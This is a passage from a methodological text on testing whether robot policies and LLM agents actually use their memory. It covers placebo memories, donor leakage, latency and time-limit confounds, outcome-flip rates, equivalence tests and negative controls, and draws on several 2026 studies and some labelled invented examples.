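A good placebo *M*′ has *I*(*M*′; *A* | *O*) = 0 and is close to the real memory in the size of each read, the number of reads and the entropy. Varying the placebo's entries matters most if a network trains on the placebo or reads many entries in one episode, because it could learn to ignore an entry that never changes. A language model that gets each note in a separate session can't detect the repetition, so every note can be the same sentence, such as "The user put the cup in a drawer."

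Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, measured these quantities in small networks that learned to imitate an expert controlling a simulated robot. In one task, an early test reveals which of 512 masses an object has. Storing the mass would take 9 bits if all 512 were equally likely, but the expert's choices don't depend on it. The trained network held only 0.03 bits in memory during the grasp. When they also trained a network to identify the mass, it stored up to 8.71 bits. A placebo that matched this entropy would need nearly 9 bits of variety, even though the information it replaced has no bearing on the expert's choices.

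The observation can also reveal the answer accidentally. Li and colleagues deliberately let the robot's observation reveal where it should place an object, and success rose from 0.59 to 0.96. A rule that looked for unusually little information in memory flagged only 1 of 96 runs, because the memories could still hold plenty of unrelated information. Measuring a memory's entropy is therefore a poor way to find such a leak, and it is better to test directly whether the current observation predicts the answer.

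### Donors that give away the answer

Suppose the experimenter gives the robot a note from another episode, chosen independently of where the cup is. Whichever drawer the note names, the cup is still equally likely to be in any of the four. The uncertainty stays at 2 bits, so the note carries 0 bits about the answer.

One donor in four will name the right drawer by chance, and it is tempting to discard those so that every donor is wrong. But then a donor that names drawer 1 rules out drawer 1. The uncertainty falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so the donor carries

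2 − log₂ 3 = log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

With *n* drawers, a donor that always indicates a wrong drawer carries log₂(*n*/(*n* − 1)) bits about the cup's location. With two drawers this is 1 bit, which is enough to locate the cup, since it must be in the other drawer.

A robot that follows its notes can't use this information and will still fail on every trial. The leak matters in practice if the network trains with the placebo, or if an agent gets feedback between trials and can learn the rule.

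Shuffling notes within a small batch produces a milder version of the same leak. Suppose there are eight trials, two for each drawer, and each trial gets a note from one of the other seven. Only one of those seven notes names the right drawer, compared with one in four by chance, so the substituted note carries about 0.05 bits. With four trials, one for each drawer, every substituted note is wrong. With forty trials, the leak is only about 0.001 bits. Drawing notes from a separate collection of episodes avoids the problem. Tiwari and colleagues apply a similar rule to their "leakage-safe" controls, which they build only from training memories and never from the trajectory under test.

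A donor from the same environment can also leak general context. Suppose half of all kitchens keep cups in the top two drawers, half keep them in the bottom two, and the cabinets look alike. A note from the same kitchen on another day names a drawer in the correct half, so it carries 1 bit.

| Note the robot receives | Entropy | Information about the answer | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
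| Its own | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Independent donor | 2 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| Always-wrong donor | 2 bits | 0.415 bits | 33% |
| Donor from the same kitchen | 2 bits | 1 bit | 50% |

All four notes have the same volume and the same entropy, so checking only those would not distinguish them.

If the robot could tell the kind of kitchen from the cabinet, the same-kitchen donor would add nothing to what the robot sees, and the real note would add only 1 bit. When the cabinets look alike, the experimenter must decide whether the kitchen's habits count as part of the memory's content. A donor from the same kitchen keeps the habits and so isolates the value of knowing the exact drawer, while one from an unrelated kitchen removes the habits too. In WorldMem, the Minecraft model, one choice of donor recovered 94% of the memory's benefit and the other 44%.

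### Reads that carry information without their text

The number of reads can also reveal the answer. Suppose the notes have one line per drawer, and the system reads them in order until it finds the cup. The number of lines read then equals the drawer number. If the experimenter replaces every line with off-topic text but keeps the number of reads, that number still conveys the full 2 bits about the cup's location. In such a system, the experimenter should take the number of reads from another, independently chosen trial, which preserves the typical rate but not this trial's rate. When the number of reads doesn't depend on the answer, matching it trial by trial is better because it removes a source of variation.

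Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found a case in which a robot relied on elapsed time to complete a memory task. The simulated robot had to pick up and place a cube a set number of times, from one to five, and then press a button. Its memory held 32 camera frames spread evenly over the episode, each stamped with its time. When the researchers made the robot stand still twice for five seconds, it succeeded in 16 of 50 episodes, down from 47. In nearly all the failures, it pressed the button too early.

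The pauses lowered success through their effect on the stored frames and time stamps. When the robot paused for just as long but the researchers kept those frames out of memory and stopped the time stamps, success returned to within three episodes of its original level. Two runs of the same condition differed on 8 of 50 episodes, so the remaining gap means little. In another test without pauses, the researchers multiplied all the time stamps by 1.5 and success fell to 18. In every failure, the robot pressed too early. Halving the stamps made it repeat the movement too many times.

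Zhang and An trace this to the training demonstrations, which proceed at a steady pace. Elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions in 89% of cases, so a placebo that replaced the images but kept the time stamps would leave much of the answer in memory. Removing the time stamps isn't enough either. A policy trained without time stamps succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes with pauses, because the idle frames still took up places in memory.

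Adding delays or dummy entries to match the timing of two conditions could therefore make a robot like this one miscount. The version with hidden pauses suggests that letting the delay happen without recording it in memory could avoid this problem.

### *Memory in the Loop*

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) studied agents that can consult a memory at every step of their reasoning. The experiments use a database that Khan develops. In the first task, a user planning a trip states five constraints, such as being vegetarian, early in a six-turn conversation and asks the agent to list them at the end. The agent can see only the last four messages.

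Without memory tools, four models from the GPT-5 family recalled none of the constraints in any of 20 runs, even when the prompt warned them that earlier messages would disappear. When instructed to restate every constraint in each reply, they recalled all of them in all 20 runs. With tools for saving and recalling notes, the models averaged from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 5.

The constraints missing from the final replies were in the database. The agents had often saved the same constraint several times in different words, and they called the recall tool only once, getting back at most eight lines. Duplicates took up two to five of those lines. In every run, the final reply contained exactly the constraints in the returned lines. The agents read nearly the same amount each time, and the score depended on how much of it was distinct and relevant.

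Khan and Lipizzi then changed the save tool to discard near-duplicates. The tool returned "saved" whether or not it stored the item, so the agent's visible conversation stayed the same and only the database contents changed.

| Model | Memory tools | Memory tools with duplicates discarded |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| gpt-5-mini | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| gpt-5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| gpt-5.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

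The researchers ran the changed version after the others, so the order could have affected the results. They later repeated all the conditions in one sitting, and three of the four models scored the same with the changed tool as before. The score for gpt-5-nano fell because in some runs it never called the recall tool.

The same device could provide a null-memory intervention if the tool returned "saved" but stored nothing. If it returned an error instead, the agent might start repeating the constraints in its replies, which works perfectly on this task and would hide the loss of the memory. The recall tool should return placebo lines, because an empty result would reveal the change.

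### Changing only the speed of a memory

Khan and Lipizzi also tested whether a memory's speed can change the outcome when its content stays the same. A model sorted 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. Before each investigation, the software searched the memory for the same alert and blocked repeat investigations. The searches in each turn shared a limit of 100 milliseconds, after which the agent carried on without checking. The researchers varied only the delay added to each search.

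| Added delay | Average checks that fit | Duplicates investigated, gpt-5-nano | Duplicates investigated, gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The figures are averages over five sets of alerts with 12 duplicates each. The memory never returned a wrong answer, so the extra duplicates all came from checks that didn't happen. This follows partly from the design, since a 110-millisecond search can't finish within a 100-millisecond allowance. With the same delay and an allowance of 500 milliseconds, gpt-5-nano investigated only 1.6 duplicates. Fetching the stored records once at the start of each turn, with no later checks, also worked well (0.6 and 0.4 duplicates). The result therefore depends on a limit that the researchers chose, but many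 real agents work under some limit.

The delays are realistic. Searching Khan's database, which runs inside the agent's own program, took about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 110 for a database in the cloud. Turning the text into a searchable vector took another 200 to 400 milliseconds over a network, or 0.03 with a small local model.

### When switching memory off also grants time

Suppose an agent has 60 seconds per task and reads its notes ten times, at 2 seconds a read. Reading takes 20 seconds, which leaves 40 for the work. Switching the memory off removes the notes and also gives the agent 50% more working time. The scores below are invented.

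| Condition | Time for the work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 40 s | 50% |
| Memory off | 60 s | 50% |
| Memory off, with ten 2-second delays | 40 s | 35% |
| Memory on, with the clock stopped during reads | 60 s | 70% |

The ordinary ablation, which compares the first two rows, shows no benefit from the memory. When working time is equal, the memory adds 15 points at 40 seconds and 20 points at 60 seconds.

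Time limits can affect benchmark results. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) finds that over half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, had run out of time. OpenAI's models scored much higher when the program running them as agents was Codex than when it was Terminus-2. Extending the time limit up to 32-fold closed most of this gap, so the difference was mainly one of speed.

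The time a memory takes varies widely. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), retrieval made up only 0.7% to 8.9% of the time one computer-using agent spent on a task, because the agent retrieved information just once. In *MemoryArena* (2026), agents with an external memory were always slower than agents with the history in their prompt. *Agent Memory* (2026) reports the opposite for questions about long chat histories. A memory system called Mem0 took under 0.1 seconds per question, while a model that processed the whole history took about 38 seconds. An experimenter therefore can't assume that removing a memory saves time, and has to measure the time in both conditions.

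### Stale observations

If the world changes while the agent is reading, a delay also makes its observation out of date. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small games of this kind, including one where the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, won 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they froze until it acted. The model and the games were the same, so the whole difference comes from timing.

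*LOLPlay* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the video game League of Legends. Lowering Astra's reasoning effort cut its average response time from 16.67 to 7.47 seconds and raised its success rate from 16.7% to 25.0%. This result is weaker evidence about the effect of delay, because lower effort also changes how the model reasons.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three clocks on the same 50 web tasks and games. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it was thinking and 14% when the clock ran in real time. It completed 30% with a simulated clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, so that server speed doesn't matter. At low effort, it completed 62% with the stopped clock and 44% with the simulated one, so extra thinking improved its decisions but made them arrive too late. In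 a memory experiment, the simulated clock would need to add time for the search and for reading the longer prompt, because it counts only generated tokens.

None of these experiments matches latency in a memory ablation, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to do so. Khan and Lipizzi vary the delay but keep the memory on. Zhang and An keep the pause length fixed and vary whether the pause enters memory, but the robot has a memory in both conditions.

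### Dummy reads, added delay and limits in steps

A dummy read runs the real search but replaces the result with a placebo. It keeps the delay, the number of reads and the amount of text the same as with real reads, so it also controls for any benefit the model gets from processing filler. It is the best choice for measuring how much the retrieved content helps the model, provided the placebo carries no information.

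Added delay suits a condition with no text at all. The pauses should come where the reads would have been, because a single 20-second wait at the start of a task takes the same time without making later observations stale. The delays should also vary as real ones do. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) describes a chatbot memory that was first reported to be several times slower than ordinary retrieval, because the averages compared came from separate runs. In a paired comparison, the median times were almost equal (1.74 and 1.77 seconds). The averages still differed by 19%, but only because of the slowest requests, with 99th percentiles of 28.3 and 12.1 seconds. A fixed extra delay could match the averages, but not the rare long waits that make an agent run out of time. Alternating the two conditions guards against slowdowns in the service.

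If an episode's limit is counted in steps, the speed of the memory doesn't affect when the episode ends, though observations can still go stale. The experimenter must also decide whether a memory read counts as a step. If it does, ten reads under a 30-step limit leave 20 steps for the task, so switching memory off gives the agent more steps, just as it would give more seconds under a time limit. Even when reads don't count as steps, memory can affect how many steps the agent needs. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that crossed a frozen grid with a limit of 50 steps. Without memory they explored slowly, and about 32% of runs reached the limit. Those timeouts are a real consequence of lacking information, and an experimenter shouldn't try to remove them. The agents without memory also fell through the ice less often (28.0% of runs) than agents that trusted outdated records of where it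 was safe (74.4%).

Matching latency removes a real disadvantage of the memory if the delay will remain when people use the system, so a company whose support agent must answer within a minute should rely on the unmatched comparison. *Agent Memory* found that response times differed a hundredfold between memory systems on the same hardware, a difference that accuracy scores don't measure. The matched comparison is more useful to a developer who could make the memory faster, for instance by moving a cloud database into the agent's own program. In the invented example, a developer who saw only the unmatched result might remove a memory that would raise the score from 50% to 70% if its reads took no time.

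## Checking the placebo and the sensitivity of the test

Suppose an experimenter replaces a robot's memory with a placebo and the robot's success rate stays the same. The robot may not depend on what its memory contains, the placebo may not have reached the network, or the test may have been too weak to detect a loss. If the success rate falls, the cause could be the missing information or a side effect of installing the placebo. The experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the memory in small steps, from no change to a different fact, and comparing neighbouring steps.

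### From an exact repeat to a different fact

| Run | Memory the robot receives | What it means if outcomes change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Its own, untouched | The system varies by itself |
| Reinstallation | Its own, taken out and put back | The procedure has side effects |
| Tiny numerical change | Its own, with every number altered as little as possible | The system magnifies small disturbances |
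| Same fact | Another episode's, in which the cup was also in drawer 3 | Details other than the drawer matter |
| Different fact | Another episode's, in which the cup was in drawer 1 | The drawer matters, provided that more outcomes change than with the same fact |

The exact repeat measures the noise floor, which was larger than every planned effect in Son and colleagues' multi-agent study. It never runs the code that installs a placebo, so even identical outcomes wouldn't show that the placebo procedure is harmless. The reinstallation control does run that code. If reinstallation changes outcomes, the code may be rounding the stored numbers, losing their time stamps or resetting a counter.

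Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the smallest change to a number moves it to the next value the computer can represent. Programmers call this one unit in the last place. For a number just above 1 in the common 32-bit format, it is about one ten-millionth. Such a change gives the robot no information about drawers, so any outcomes it alters show how sensitive the system's behaviour is to irrelevant changes. The nearest equivalent for a text note is a one-character edit, such as an extra space.

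A memory from another episode also differs in lighting, route and time of day. The same-fact run includes these differences but keeps the drawer the same. If the donor memories in the two runs are otherwise equally unlike the robot's own, the extra changes in the different-fact run are due to the drawer.

### Counting the outcomes that flip

Luo and colleagues combine most of these steps in their Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol. The protocol tests whether memory has a net benefit, under what conditions it can help, whether changing it alters outcomes, and whether those effects depend on the facts the task requires.

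Let *Y*ᵢ(A) be 1 if the robot succeeds on trial *i* with its normal memory and 0 if it fails, and let *Y*ᵢ(X) be its result on the same trial after a change X. Suppose that X turns *b* successes into failures and *c* failures into successes. Over *n* trials,

net benefit: *D*(X) = (1/*n*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ(A) − *Y*ᵢ(X)] = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

outcome flips: ρ(X) = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*Y*ᵢ(A) ≠ *Y*ᵢ(X)] = (*b* + *c*)/*n*,

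where **1** counts 1 for every trial on which the two results differ. If a placebo turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes in 100 trials, the net benefit is zero although 20% of outcomes have flipped. An experimenter who looked only at success rates would conclude that the placebo did nothing.

The effect that is specific to the fact is the difference between two flip rates, averaged over tasks:

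θ = ρ(different fact) − ρ(same fact).

This measure misses any benefit that doesn't depend on the chosen fact. In Tiwari and colleagues' video model, the average memory worked as well as the correct one. Such a memory would help greatly and still leave θ near zero.

Under the protocol, an effect counts as fact-specific only if the lower confidence limit of θ exceeds both zero and the upper confidence limit of the flip rate for the tiny change. This seems too strict, because subtracting the same-fact flips already removes the flips that any disturbance would cause. Luo and colleagues wrote the four questions and these rules after their experiments ended, although they had fixed some criteria for individual experiments in advance.

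### Remember Color

In Remember Color, a coloured cube appears and then disappears, and a simulated robot arm must touch the cube of that colour among three or five. Each trial has two attempts, and the system carries its records from the first to the second. At the start of the second attempt, Luo and colleagues replaced the contents of the records but kept the keys used to search them, so the system's initial search selected the same records as before.

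| Change to the memory | Outcomes flipped, of 388 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0 | 0% |
| One unit in the last place, with installation | 46 | 11.9% |
| Same fact | 51 | 13.1% |
| Different fact | 55 | 14.2% |

Most of the flips also appear when the robot gets back its own memory with an imperceptible change. An experimenter who had only the first and last rows would miss this, and would probably conclude that the robot was using the colour in its memory. A memory with a different fact produces only four more flips than one with the same fact. Averaged over the two tasks, θ is 1.03 percentage points.

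The exact repeat skipped the installation code, while the run with the tiny change used it. No run reinstalled the memory unchanged, so the 11.9% combines the effects of the numerical change and the installation. A reinstallation run would have separated the two with little extra work. If it had flipped about 46 outcomes, the researchers would have known to look for a fault in the code.

The flips mostly cancelled, so success fell by only 3.6 points with three colours and 2.1 points with five. With three colours, the different fact flipped 31 of 193 outcomes, and the published rates imply 19 losses and 12 gains. With five, it flipped 24 of 195, with 14 losses and 10 gains.

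The robot's first movements also suggest that the fact mattered little. Same-fact memories changed the first action by 0.0236 on average, and different-fact memories changed it by 0.0195. The same-fact average is higher because a few donors had unusually large effects. The medians are 0.0059 for same-fact memories and 0.0073 for different-fact memories. The tiny change moved the first action by 0.0064 on average, about as much as a typical real donor did.

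We can learn little from these results about whether robots can use remembered facts, because the second attempt shows the colour again. The robot also barely does the task, which makes it a poor subject for testing memory, since it doesn't act even on a colour it has just seen. In a separate run without memory carried between attempts, the same trained network succeeded 34.0% of the time with three colours and 23.5% with five, compared with 33.3% and 20.0% for a single random choice.

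Success is also a coarse measure of choice when the robot is mostly wrong. If the robot switches from one wrong cube to another, its decision changes but the outcome is still a failure. Even if it chose again at random among five cubes, only 2 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 32% of outcomes would flip. Recording which cube the robot touched would have made the comparison more sensitive.

### Checking that the substitute arrives

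With text notes, an experimenter can search the logged prompts to check that the placebo reached the model. With a learned memory bank, the experimenter needs to record which entries the network read at each step and whether they still held the substituted content.

Luo and colleagues define coverage as the share of trials in which every search during the attempt selected at least one substituted record that the system hadn't modified since. In Remember Color, coverage was between 70% and 83%. The robot read the substituted records at its first search in every trial, but it kept writing new records, which replaced some of the substituted ones or merged with them. A merged record still kept six of its eight substituted fields, so the robot received substituted content more often than the coverage suggests. Still, the result applies to a substituted memory that the robot partly overwrote during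 the attempt.

Replacing the content at every read avoids this problem. The researchers did this in Shell Game, a task where a robot must touch the cup hiding a ball. In each of two tests, the substituted content was present at the decision in all 2,400 trials.

They had earlier tried a single installation in Shell Game. Same-fact and different-fact memories each flipped 12 of 396 outcomes, so θ was exactly zero. They later withdrew this as evidence, partly because coverage was only 61% to 68% in the trials they checked, and they had not planned a delivery check. The substitute may not have lasted until the decision, so this zero is no more informative than one from a memory that was never on.

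Experimenters also need to check that the no-memory condition was applied as intended. In one Shell Game test, the researchers counted 4,600 blocked reads for each of the robot's two memory banks. They also checked that both banks were empty at the start of each attempt, since leftover records could have made the two conditions more alike.

### Checking that the test could detect an effect

An oracle condition gives the system the right fact or decision directly, much as *MemTrace* supplied the right evidence. This shows how much the score could rise with better memory. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* compares its robot with one that receives the correct next step throughout each task. On a peg-insertion task, even that robot succeeds only 15.6% of the time, so the difficulty is mostly in the movement, and an experiment on this task could easily miss the benefit of a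 useful memory. On RouteStick, the robot with memory reaches 53.3% and the oracle 55.6%, so better memory could add at most about two percentage points.

An experimenter can also create an effect of known size and see whether the test detects it. In Remember Color, Luo and colleagues added a small push to the robot's actions, and the direction of the push depended on the colour in the substituted memory.

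| Size of the push | θ | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −2.6 points | No |
| 0.001 | +2.3 points | No |
| 0.01 | +2.1 points | No |
| 0.02 | +7.2 points | Yes |
| 0.05 | +8.8 points | Yes |

A push of 0.02 in a direction unrelated to the colour gave a θ of zero, with an interval from −3.6 to +3.6. The test can therefore detect a fact-dependent effect of about seven points, and an ordinary disturbance doesn't produce a false positive, but the test could easily miss an effect of two points. The researchers added the push after the network had chosen its action, so this check doesn't show whether the network reads colours from its memory.

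The scoring rule can hide an effect of any size. Shell Game counts any touch of the correct cup as success, even if the robot has already touched a wrong one. In one study with 200 trials per condition, the robot succeeded 177 times with memory and 178 times without. In each condition, only 88 of those successes began with the correct cup. The robot may have been touching the cups in turn, in which case remembering the right one would hardly affect its score. Ending each trial after the first cup the robot touches would have made the task a better test.

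### Why a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove a placebo inert

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. A small or noisy experiment rarely produces surprising data, even when there is an effect. The interval for the dumpling passage's effect on DeepSeek, for example, included zero but also a loss larger than any benefit that *VibeMemBench* found for real memories.

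To show that a placebo is practically harmless, the experimenter has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test takes these steps:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter. This is the margin.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference above the margin in one direction, and then whether they rule out one above it in the other, each at the 5% level.
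3. Conclude that the conditions are equivalent only if both tests succeed. This happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

Suppose that reinstalling a robot's memory flips 12 outcomes in 100 trials, with seven losses and five gains, for a net loss of 2 percentage points. The standard test for paired results uses only the flips, and a seven-to-five split is not significant (*p* = 0.77). But the 90% confidence interval for the net loss runs from about −4 to +8 points, so if the largest acceptable loss is 5 points, the experiment hasn't shown the procedure to be harmless. With 800 trials and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0 to 4 points, and the procedure would pass.

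The flip rate determines how many trials such a test needs. When the true difference is zero, an experiment has about an 80% chance of passing if

*n* ≈ 8.6 ρ/*m*²,

where *m* is the margin. With a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 5 points, this is about 410 trials. With a flip rate of 27%, it is about 930. Many memory ablations use far fewer.

In Remember Color, Luo and colleagues had chosen an equivalence margin of 7.5 points for θ. The 90% interval, −2.3 to +4.4, fell within that margin, so the effects of the same fact and a different fact counted as equivalent. This is stronger than reporting no significant difference, but the margin was generous. The different fact flipped only 14.2% of outcomes, so the margin would allow about half of those flips to depend on the fact. The upper end of the interval still allows about 31% of them to.

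The researchers chose the margin because the experiment seemed able to meet it in a simulation that assumed a 5% flip rate for the same fact. The actual rate was 13.1%, which made the test less precise. When they later repeated the simulation with a realistic rate, the test found equivalence 91% of the time if the true θ was zero, 70% if it was 2.5 points, 29% if it was 5 points and 5% if it was 7.5 points. The test can therefore rule out large fact-specific effects but is poor at distinguishing a small one from none. A better way to choose a margin is to start from the smallest effect that would change someone's decision and then work out how many trials that requires.

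An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. When the researchers blacked out the robot's cameras in Shell Game, blocking memory reads turned nine successes into failures and one failure into a success among 200 trials. The difference of 4 percentage points is significant (*p* = 0.02), but its upper limit of 7.7 points is below the 10-point threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful benefit.

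The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, can also mislead when very few outcomes flip. It draws new samples from the observed trials, so if no outcomes flipped, every new sample will also have none, and the interval shrinks to exactly zero. As a check, Luo and colleagues used exact binomial limits, which still allow a difference of about 1.5 percentage points for zero flips in 200 trials.

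### ChainBench and a reader that responds to facts

ChainBench avoids the main weaknesses of Remember Color. The closed drawers hide the answer, the robot gets one choice, and Luo and colleagues score the decision separately from the movement.

| Condition | Correct drawer | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled records | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| Full memory | 100% | 74.3% |
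| Oracle decision | 100% | 74.3% |

Memory raised success by 35 percentage points, turning 71 failures into successes and no successes into failures. The arm still failed on about a quarter of trials after a correct decision, so better memory could not have raised the score further. Poor movement also explains the low score without memory, since 53.0% correct decisions multiplied by 74.3% successful movements gives 39.3%.

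Full memory and the oracle have the same success rate by construction. The researchers recorded one attempt to open each of the two drawers in every trial, and each condition used the recording for the drawer it chose. Reusing these recordings removed a lot of noise. When the researchers sent the arm the same instruction twice, about 27% of outcomes changed, and a one-byte edit to the instruction made no detectable difference beyond that. With this much noise, comparing same-fact and different-fact memories by task success would have needed a very large number of trials.

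They therefore made that comparison with decisions alone, on 401 trials. A fixed program, the scripted reader, compared the visual features of a stored record with the average for each drawer and chose the closer match. Making a tiny change to the record, or substituting one with the same fact, altered none of its decisions. Substituting a record with a different fact altered all 401. This pattern would be strong evidence of fact use in any system, and it shows that the procedure can detect such use. It is less informative about robots in general, since the reader is a short program designed to choose a drawer based on the record.

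The perfect decisions in the main test also depended on a memory prepared to hold only the latest version of each fact. In a larger set of 403 trials, one version had to pick from all the records, including six misleading ones from the same scene. It chose correctly only 5.7 points more often than with no memory, and the interval included zero (−0.7 to +12.2). The full configuration gained 48.9 points on the same trials. The two versions also differ in whether they check that a relevant record is present, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But the 35-point gain shows how much correct records can help a robot, not whether it could maintain them by itself.

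### Changing an action and guiding it

A robot's memory can change its action without helping it choose. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* separates these possibilities by giving a robot policy memories of two different pasts while keeping its current inputs the same. In one task, Put Back, the robot has taken a block from a tray and must return it there. The trays are empty, and the camera image, arm position and instruction are the same whichever tray the block came from. The researchers query the policy once with each memory, using the same random settings, and save both actions.

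They then score both actions in both possible worlds. Let *V*₀(*A*₁) be how much the action chosen with memory 1 would help if the block belonged in tray 0, and so on. The value of matching the memory to the world is

*U* = ½ [*V*₀(*A*₀) − *V*₀(*A*₁) + *V*₁(*A*₁) − *V*₁(*A*₀)].

If the robot always goes to tray 0, the two actions are the same and *U* is zero, no matter how often tray 0 is right.

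A policy called Mem-0 changed its action in all 64 Put Back pairs. It favoured the correct tray in 72.9% of decisions, and *U* was positive (0.185). But it was correct with both memories under all three random settings in only 20 of the 64 pairs. Independent coin flips would produce about one such pair, so the policy was using its memory, but not dependably. An average over all four positions would have hidden that its errors were concentrated at one, where it was right 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% at the others.

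The second task, Swap, requires moving two identical blocks among three trays. At a later decision, the same policy changed its action in all 24 pairs but never changed its choice of tray. It was right half the time only because one of the two memories always matched the tray it preferred. Measured only by how much the action changed, Swap would have looked slightly more dependent on memory than Put Back (0.059 against 0.054). The researchers say that memory guides an action only when it leads the robot to the choice its past requires.

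### Replacing and restoring a robot's history

Two policies, Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++, failed in all 48 continuations of ordinary Put Back episodes when the same researchers gave them the opposite history partway through. When the policies instead received a reconstruction of their own history, BridgeVLA++ succeeded in all 48 continuations and Mem-0 in 47, so the replacement procedure didn't cause the failures with the opposite history. In its one failure with its own history, Mem-0 chose the right target but didn't complete the movement. In a separate group of Mem-0 episodes, restoring the policy's own memory exactly reproduced its saved actions and the path of the block, a result that the Remember Color experiment lacks.

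The policies also didn't behave as if they had simply lost their memories. In that separate group, Mem-0 first headed for the donor's target 58 to 67 percentage points more often with the opposite history than with a cleared one.

When the researchers replaced the history early in the episode, none of their short-term measurements showed which target the robot was heading for, but all 24 continuations with each history later went to the target in that history. An experimenter who measured only the next few movements would have concluded that the memory did nothing.

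To control for irrelevant parts of the past, the researchers made the robot take one of two detours before reaching the same present situation. The detours involved the same number of memory updates and had no bearing on which tray was correct. The policy chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other. The 90% interval for the difference lay within a margin of 10 points, so the equivalence test succeeded, though only for those two detours.

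Their restoration test reverses an ablation. If clearing a memory lowers success because the content is lost, putting the content back should raise success again. Mem-0 stores recent observations and one older 4,096-byte entry, the anchor. The researchers cleared the whole store in 36 Swap episodes, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restored the anchor, the full history or nothing.

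| Condition | Successes, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Never cleared | 26 |
| Cleared, nothing restored | 6 |
| Cleared, anchor restored | 20 |
| Cleared, full history restored | 20 |

Restoring the anchor turned 15 failures into successes and one success into a failure, a gain of 38.9 points (95% interval 27.8 to 50.0). Without restoration, the system had filled the anchor's slot with a newer observation rather than leaving it empty. The comparison is therefore close to a placebo test, with a real memory from the wrong moment as the substitute, so the gain probably comes from the original anchor's content.

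The equal scores for the anchor and the full history are less informative than they look, because the robot had refilled its recent observations by the time of the restoration, so the two restored memories were identical. Neither restoration brought success back to 26, probably because the robot had already made mistakes it couldn't undo.

The audit was much less conclusive on a physical robot with two arms. Exchanging its memories changed the joint positions by 0.0076 radians on average, while changing the random settings moved them by 0.0674, nearly nine times as much. In 16 exchanges during Put Back, the robot followed the new memory's direction three times, moved the opposite way three times and kept its original direction nine times. Repeating the same physical run didn't reliably reproduce the robot's direction, so these counts are not evidence that memory guided it.

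### Tasks that the memory should not affect

Negative-control tasks are most convincing when the experimenter picks them in advance. In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, the researchers used the program's code and records of normal runs to decide which tasks needed each part of the memory, and they did this before adding up the results.

| Part removed | Change on tasks that need it | Change on the other tasks |
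|---|---|---|
| Stored route | −68.0 points | −3.4 points |
| Count of events so far | −62.0 points | −1.2 points |
| Objects shown in a demonstration | −44.7 points | −0.9 points |
| Which container hides which object | −53.0 points | +0.9 points |

General damage can't explain losses that are this much larger on the tasks that need the memory. But the 3.4-point drop on the fourteen tasks that don't need the stored route may not be due to chance, although the researchers suggest it is. The published totals imply that removing the route changed at most 72 outcomes on these tasks, with 24 more losses than gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, an imbalance this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weak because this is the largest of several such comparisons, but a cautious estimate of the route's value would subtract the 3.4 points from 68.0, leaving 64.6 points.

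An overall average would have hidden most of the effect. Removing the route lowered success by an average of only 11.5 points across all sixteen tasks, because only two of them use it.

The researchers also ran the system twice with settings that should have made no difference. Between the two runs, 11.9% of 2,400 outcomes flipped, although average success changed by only 0.42 points. The flip rate in Remember Color was coincidentally the same. With so much variation between runs, a few flips on a single task mean very little.

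The most useful negative controls are tasks on which the system builds the memory but never reads it. A task that doesn't involve the memory can't reveal a side effect of disabling the software that builds it. In one test, the researchers removed two tools that help the robot keep track of which object is which. On tasks where the robot later used this information to act, successes fell from 147 to 49 out of 200. On tasks where the tools normally ran but the robot never used the result, successes went from 154 to 157. Both groups of tasks lost the same tools and computation, so the fall of 49 percentage points must come from what the tools contributed to the memory that the robot read.

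## A worked experiment, from raw scores to a claim

The experiment in this section and its variations are invented. A robot with a learned memory bank does the four-drawer task in 400 episodes, with one try in each. In this version, the person who puts the cup away usually leaves the drawer slightly open, but the robot's camera often misses the gap. Because the gap is sometimes visible, a robot without memory can do better than the 25% it would get by guessing.

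The researchers run every episode under every condition, with the same starting position and random settings, and shuffle the order of the conditions. They draw donor memories from a separate set of episodes, without regard to where the cup is. In the blank condition, the memory bank is empty, so the network skips the search and receives zeros.

| Condition | Successes, of 400 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
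| Intact memory | 296 | 74% |
| Own memory taken out and put back | 292 | 73% |
| Donor memory | 236 | 59% |
| Blank memory | 192 | 48% |
| Capacity-matched network retrained without memory | 240 | 60% |
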